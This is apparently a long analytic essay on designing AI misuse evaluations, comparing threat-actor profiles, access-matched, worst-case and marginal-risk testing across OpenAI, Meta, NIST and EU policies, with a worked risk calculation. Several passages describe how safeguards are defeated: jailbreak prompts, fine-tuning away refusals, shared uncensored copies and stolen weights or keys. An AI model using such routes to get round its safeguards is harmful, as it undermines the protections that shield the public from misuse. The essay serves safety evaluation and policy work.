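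A hint can represent knowledge that the user already has. Without hints, for example, every model failed in OpenAI's simulated networks, but an experienced intruder might know what the hints revealed, so these failures are weak evidence of what such a user could do with a model. Zhang proposes giving the model completed subtasks for this purpose, so that it doesn't fail at a step the user wouldn't need help with. If the hints contain more than the user would know, the test will overstate how dangerous the model is in that user's hands.

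### Matching the test to the person

Zhang turns these choices into a design rule for each of the taxonomy's six attributes.

| Assumption about the person | What Zhang would have the evaluator do |
|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Match the effort put into elicitation, from jailbreak prompts to fine-tuning |
| Knowledge of the subject | Provide the subtasks that the person could already complete |
| Organisation | Run several sessions and let participants divide the work |
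| Infrastructure | Explain why the software and equipment match what the person would have |
| Money | Set a budget close to what the person could spend |
| Time | Allow for the time participants need to get used to the test |

For the five-person criminal group, Zhang suggests a series of continuous sessions instead of the planning tasks needed for the graduate researcher. The sessions would test whether the model speeds up research on a target.

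The participants in Active Site's trial were beginners who worked alone, had 156 hours over eight weeks, and used a laboratory that few beginners could afford. According to the table, they most resemble a student with access to a university laboratory. A reader who saw only the word "novice" could easily but mistakenly apply the results to a man in a rented flat as well.

In 2026, RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion about tests of AI in biology. According to Zhang's account of their work, even small differences in participants' expertise, resources or working conditions can have large and unexpected effects on results. The effects grow when readers compare studies that don't state their assumptions about these factors. The researchers recommend specifying who the participants are and what they have to work with before comparing results.

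In Anthropic's virus protocol trials, the group using Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors on average (5.6) than the group using the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6). Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Each group had about ten people, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also be due to the extra day, and a reader who didn't know about that day might conclude that the newer model was less helpful.

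Zhang's rules are sensible but untested, and they leave the hardest conversions to the evaluator. They don't specify how many attempts $10,000 represents, or how many hours of a participant's work would match six months of an attacker's. Two evaluators could therefore agree on a profile and still design very different tests.

To make those decisions visible, Zhang proposes that companies describe their threat actors in their safety policies, and that the report published with each new model explain how its tests dealt with all six attributes. Outside auditors would check both documents, much as other auditors certify companies' quality management under the international standard ISO 9001, and would keep dangerous details out of the public register. Companies would file each profile before they knew the results, as economists do when they register trials.

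Active Site's trial gives some idea of how this could work. The researchers registered their main measure of success before participants began. They later lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, but they did so before learning which participants had used models, and they disclosed the change. A developer that files its profile in advance would similarly find it harder to decide, after a worrying result, that the participants had been too skilled to count as novices.

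## Should evaluations be calibrated to different populations?

Even with a precise description of a threat actor, developers still have to decide which threat actor to test for. One position is to test each release against the people who can access it, so that a consumer app and a downloadable model get different tests. A second is to test every model against the strongest attacker who might plausibly misuse it. A third is to test only what a release adds to the tools people already have. Companies and governments often combine these positions, sometimes in one document, although they can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

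The disagreement is about misuse. When an app harms its own users, there is no strongest attacker to test for, so tests for that harm have to represent the app's users, whatever the developer decides about misuse.

### Matching the test to access

The best argument for matching tests to access is that the same weights can be much more dangerous in one release than in another. Holding back an app because of abilities that only fine-tuning brings out would deprive people of a useful product without stopping an attack. Testers also have limited time, and retraining a model that outsiders can't retrain leaves them less time to test the jailbreaks that app users will try.

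OpenAI and Meta both have policies that tie evaluations to how a model will be released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should tailor their effort to "the level of expected access", for example by fine-tuning the model if the company will release the weights. Releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning can also require new tests of an existing model. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta replaced its earlier policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, according to the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, Meta designs its evaluations around how it will deploy a model and updates its published report if a closed model becomes open.

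How people access a model affects tests of its safeguards even more than tests of its ability. OpenAI lists three claims that could show a model is safe from malicious users: they can't get past its refusals, monitoring will stop them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. All three can be true of a hosted model, but once the weights are public, only the claim about refusals remains, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

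Matching an evaluation to a population works only if the developer knows who can reach the model. Stolen keys, resold accounts and shared jailbreaks let in people the release plan leaves out. The match is also hard for outsiders to check. In its policy, as Zhang quotes it, Microsoft asks testers to extrapolate their resources to "those available to actors" but doesn't give a budget. Zhang argues that no one can check a promise of realism until the developer specifies the actor. Otherwise, a company that wants a reassuring result could assume a weak user and still describe its test as realistic.

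### Testing for the strongest attacker

If evaluators test every model against the strongest plausible attacker, they don't have to guess who will use it. If a professional team can fine-tune a model, give it the best tools and still not get dangerous help, nobody else is likely to get that help from the same weights. The result also stays useful if the release plan changes.

OpenAI and Meta each adopt part of this position. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract, by using the highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a minimum because people keep finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities. Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards and aims for an upper bound. But it uses the tools available "for the proposed deployment scenario", so this bound depends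 partly on the release plan.

Tse and colleagues reserve worst-case testing for open-weight models. They want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced team could get a downloaded model to do, but would let providers test a hosted model as they intend to run it, with its refusals and monitoring in place.

Worst-case testing assumes that testers can imitate the strongest attacker. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that developers may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. It also warns that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt.

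The most capable attackers may gain the least from a model. A state laboratory already employs virologists, so a model that answers virology questions well may save it a little time, while the same answers could let novices attempt something they couldn't before. A trial that recruited only experts and found little uplift would be poor evidence about novices, who could gain more from a model even though they can't elicit more from it than experts can.

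Very strict tests can also stop distinguishing between models. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible. That month David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If no leading model can pass, the test doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model through an app, to vetted users or as a download.

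### Testing what a release adds

The main argument for testing only marginal risk is that refusing to release a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally good one, and it deprives researchers and defenders of the benefits. NIST limits its guidelines to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. It notes that malicious actors may already have tools that suit them better, and that controls on physical materials may matter much more than what a model can do.

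The answer depends on the baseline, and developers and governments use very different ones.

| Decision | Baseline |
|---|---|
| NIST: how risky a model is | Tools that threat actors have now, including other AI models |
| OpenAI: whether a model reaches "High" in biology | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Meta: which catastrophic outcomes to plan for | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |
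| OpenAI: whether to relax its own safeguards | Another developer's dangerous model, released with weaker safeguards |
| Tse and colleagues: how thoroughly to test an open model | The best closed models |

NIST's baseline rises with every release, so if ten companies publish equally dangerous models, only the first adds much risk by that measure. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Meta's exclusion of general-purpose AI prevent this, so all ten models would count as dangerous. But a company may then have to restrict a model even though anyone can already download one with the same abilities.

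Under a separate clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer can still influence how strict OpenAI's requirements are.

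Marginal analysis also assumes that the existing alternative is available to the same people, which is a problem for Tse and colleagues' comparison with closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that outperform the best closed ones, standardised testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. But an open model that trails the best closed ones can still be the most capable model that anybody can run without safeguards. An attacker who can't get past the filters on a hosted model gains little from that model. For an open release, the better baseline is the best model people can already download.

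Even with the right baseline, few developers do the work the comparison requires. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### What the EU code and NIST ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to match tests to populations. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, so several of the best-known publishers of open weights would have to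 show compliance in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models. Its Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the expected use of the model, including its tools. Expected use covers products that the company is planning or considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out similar use of its own model.

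These standards let the company decide which misuse actors are relevant, because it writes the risk scenarios. A scenario with a weak attacker would call for weak elicitation. Other requirements limit this freedom. Elicitation must be state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating the model. The company must also report to the EU's AI Office how the risks with safeguards in place compare to the risks when testers have fully elicited the model. The code therefore requires both a matched test and something close to a worst-case one.

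Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of risk that companies must consider, including the release strategy, the number of business users and end users, how easily an adversary could remove the safeguards, and the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Companies use this list to identify risks, not to design tests, so it contains no rule for converting 800 million users into a sample size. But a company that ignored the difference between an app and downloadable weights would have trouble showing that it had followed the code. Safeguards must also be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks for the way the company distributes the model.

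The code is less clear about ordinary app users. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code mentions public mental health and non-consensual intimate images only as examples to consider when looking for further risks. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. People could make fake nude images before Grok made it easy, so a provider could argue that this harm doesn't qualify, even if it has many victims.

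The code also contains two marginal tests. A company does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one people can already download. That makes sense only if the comparison covers each dangerous subject, since a model can be worse overall but better at biology. A company can also skip independent external testing of a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as safe. This exemption applies only if the company knows of no difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially. A company that published the weights of a hosted model would probably not qualify, even though the weights hadn't changed.

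NIST asks developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access to the model or dividing a hard task into easier parts. NIST also asks developers to consider which ways of getting past the safeguards may become public, and how quickly they could respond.

NIST's most useful suggestion is to find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds. If testers can't get a working exploit through an API but can after fine-tuning the weights, the developer knows that hosting the model helps prevent the attack. If testers also succeed through the API, hosting hasn't prevented the attack, though publishing the weights would still matter for other reasons. This takes more work than testing one kind of access, but it gives a result for each way of releasing the model.

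### A worked example

An invented example shows how access changes which attackers matter most. Suppose that 10,000 ill-intentioned novices and 100 skilled people each try once to carry out an attack with a new model. For each group:

expected successes = people × chance of getting full help × chance of then succeeding

In all three cases below, a novice with full help succeeds 0.01% of the time and a skilled person with full help succeeds 1% of the time. People without full help always fail. Only the chances of getting full help differ between the cases.

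| Release | Novices who get full help | Skilled people who get full help | Novices' expected successes | Skilled people's expected successes | Total | Novices' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.1% (10 people) | 20% (20 people) | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.5% |
| Weights published, no uncensored copy | 1% (100 people) | 90% (90 people) | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| Uncensored copy shared | 60% (6,000 people) | 95% (95 people) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 39% |

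Publishing the weights makes the total number of expected successes about 4.5 times as large, and nearly all of the increase comes from skilled people who can remove the refusals themselves. Sharing an uncensored copy adds another 0.64 expected successes, 0.59 of them from novices. This is because 6,000 novices now get full help instead of 100, though they are no better at carrying out the attack than before.

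Suppose a better model makes novices with full help ten times as likely to succeed, while skilled people gain nothing. For the hosted model, the total barely changes, from 0.201 to 0.21. With an uncensored copy in circulation, the total rises from 1.55 to 6.95, and novices account for 86% of the new total. An evaluator who found this improvement in an uplift trial could reasonably treat it as minor for a well-guarded hosted model and as the main danger for an open one.

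A test of only the strongest attacker would miss both changes, because that attacker's chance of success with full help is 1% in every row of the table and stays at 1% after the novices improve. Matching the tests to access is more accurate, as long as the evaluator of an open model assumes somebody will share an uncensored copy. An evaluator who stopped at the second row would conclude that novices hardly matter.

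The marginal view counts only the expected successes that a release adds. Suppose an older uncensored model is already in circulation and would lead to 1.3 expected successes by itself. If the new model replaced it and raised the total to 1.55, its release would add only 0.25. But five such releases would raise the total from 1.3 to 2.55, almost doubling it, although each looked acceptable when judged separately.

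Real evaluators don't know most of these numbers. With 1,000 skilled people instead of 100, the total in the last row would be 10.1 and the novices' share only 6%. The answer depends heavily on the number of attackers, and Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed widely about that number. The example also leaves out repeated attempts, partial help and people who move from one group to the other as they learn. It is more useful for showing which facts an evaluator needs than for estimating a real model's risk.

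### Should open weights have lower limits?

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open model as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. In their account, a model is too dangerous when the environment in which people use it, the people or faults that could cause harm, and the model's capability together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm. Publishing the weights puts the model in more varied and less supervised environments and gives more threat actors access to it. If society's resilience stays the same, a less capable model is then enough to exceed it.

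Tse and colleagues argue for a lower limit but don't specify how much lower. In the worked example, the total with an uncensored copy is about 7.7 times the hosted total of 0.201. To bring it down to 0.201, a model would have to be so much less helpful that novices succeeded about 0.0013% of the time and skilled people 0.13%. Other assumptions would give a different factor.

They would sort releases into three zones. A developer could publish the weights in full only if the risk remained broadly acceptable even after others had modified the model. For intermediate risks, it could release the model in stages or restrict access. If the model crossed a red line, such as one for biological threats, the developer would suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

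Lowering the limit for open models because users can remove refusals could count that danger twice. Tse and colleagues want developers to test open models after tampering, and such a test already captures the loss of refusals. A lower limit makes more sense as an allowance for what the test leaves out: the number of people who can use the model, the lack of monitoring, and the inability to recall it.

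Releasing open weights is irreversible, which justifies some caution even if there are few attackers. NIST suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they anticipate in the real world, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. The margin could allow for people learning to improve the model or get around its safeguards after release, which they can keep doing indefinitely with open weights.

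One reply, which Tse and colleagues make themselves, is that open weights also help defenders. A security team can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on its own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without sending sensitive data to a provider or depending on the provider's filters. Tse and colleagues suggest that limits could rise over time if open communities find threats and build defences. OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards would obstruct legitimate security work supports part of this reply, because restrictions on a hosted model hinder defenders too.

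Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard against every kind of attack, and defenders of important systems can't fully trust AI tools that still make mistakes. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Tse and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them.

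The reply is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it, although the fix still has to reach every machine. A protocol for growing a pathogen doesn't help defenders as quickly, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute than software updates. Lowering the limit only for biology is therefore easier to justify than lowering it for every subject.

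Another reply is that a lower limit achieves little when an equally capable model is already available for download. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This argument applies to developers who follow others, but not to the first to publish weights with a dangerous new ability. The case for a lower limit is therefore strongest when a release gives people an ability they could not download before. Followers' releases also matter if each new model is slightly better than the last, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly.

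### When the population changes after the test

A test that matches today's users can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because its users can change. If the company plans that change, it can fix the problem by testing again. OpenAI and Meta provide for retesting when they release weights, and Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the method of release changes. The new test has to come before the release, since a worrying result is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

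Theft gives no such warning. NIST advises developers to build a model that depends on confidentiality only after they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. In the worked example, suppose a hosted model had a 5% chance of being stolen and shared without its refusals. The expected total would be:

0.95 × 0.201 + 0.05 × 1.55 ≈ 0.27

That is about a third higher than the total without theft. A developer that tested the model only against app users would have no estimate for the second term. The developer therefore needs at least one test that assumes the attacker has the weights, even for a model it never intends to publish.

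Other companies' open models matter even if nothing is stolen. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Zhang says the gap is closing rapidly and that open models already seem to match or surpass closed ones in some areas. For example, when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it had the best results at searching and browsing the web as an agent.

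Unless the gap between hosted and open-weight models widens, a new ability in a hosted model will probably be available for download within about a year, and perhaps much sooner. The hosted model's developer can't prevent this, but its tests can give early warning. An uplift trial with refusals switched off may overestimate what the developer's app users can do now, yet give a fair idea of what people with an uncensored model will be able to do later. Governments and software companies could use the time in between to fix flaws or tighten controls on materials.

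The warning may come too late. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year would leave about six months between them, which is the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and much longer to organise. By the time such a trial is published, people may be able to download a model as good as the ones it tested.

The gap is probably longer for novices. The best open model may be too large for an ordinary computer, and a novice also has to wait for somebody to remove its refusals or offer it as a service. General benchmark scores don't measure dangerous knowledge. A developer that filters its training data might produce a model close to the frontier overall but much further behind in biology. Evaluators would need to track the gap separately for each dangerous subject, and for models that people without special hardware can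 run.

A short gap also makes arguments about marginal risk more tempting. OpenAI could be considering its clause on other developers' releases within months of reaching a new level of capability. The publisher of an open model could argue that a rival will release an equally good one in, say, three months anyway, so publishing now adds only three months of risk. If the totals in the worked example were for one year, moving from the hosted case to a shared uncensored copy three months early would add (1.55 − 0.201) ÷ 4, or about 0.34 expected successes.

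That calculation is correct only if the rival would publish regardless. If the rival is waiting to see what others do, the first release may lead it to publish sooner. Several developers could each publish because they expected the others to, and each could correctly say it had added only a few months of risk, even though none of the weights would have been public if they had all waited.
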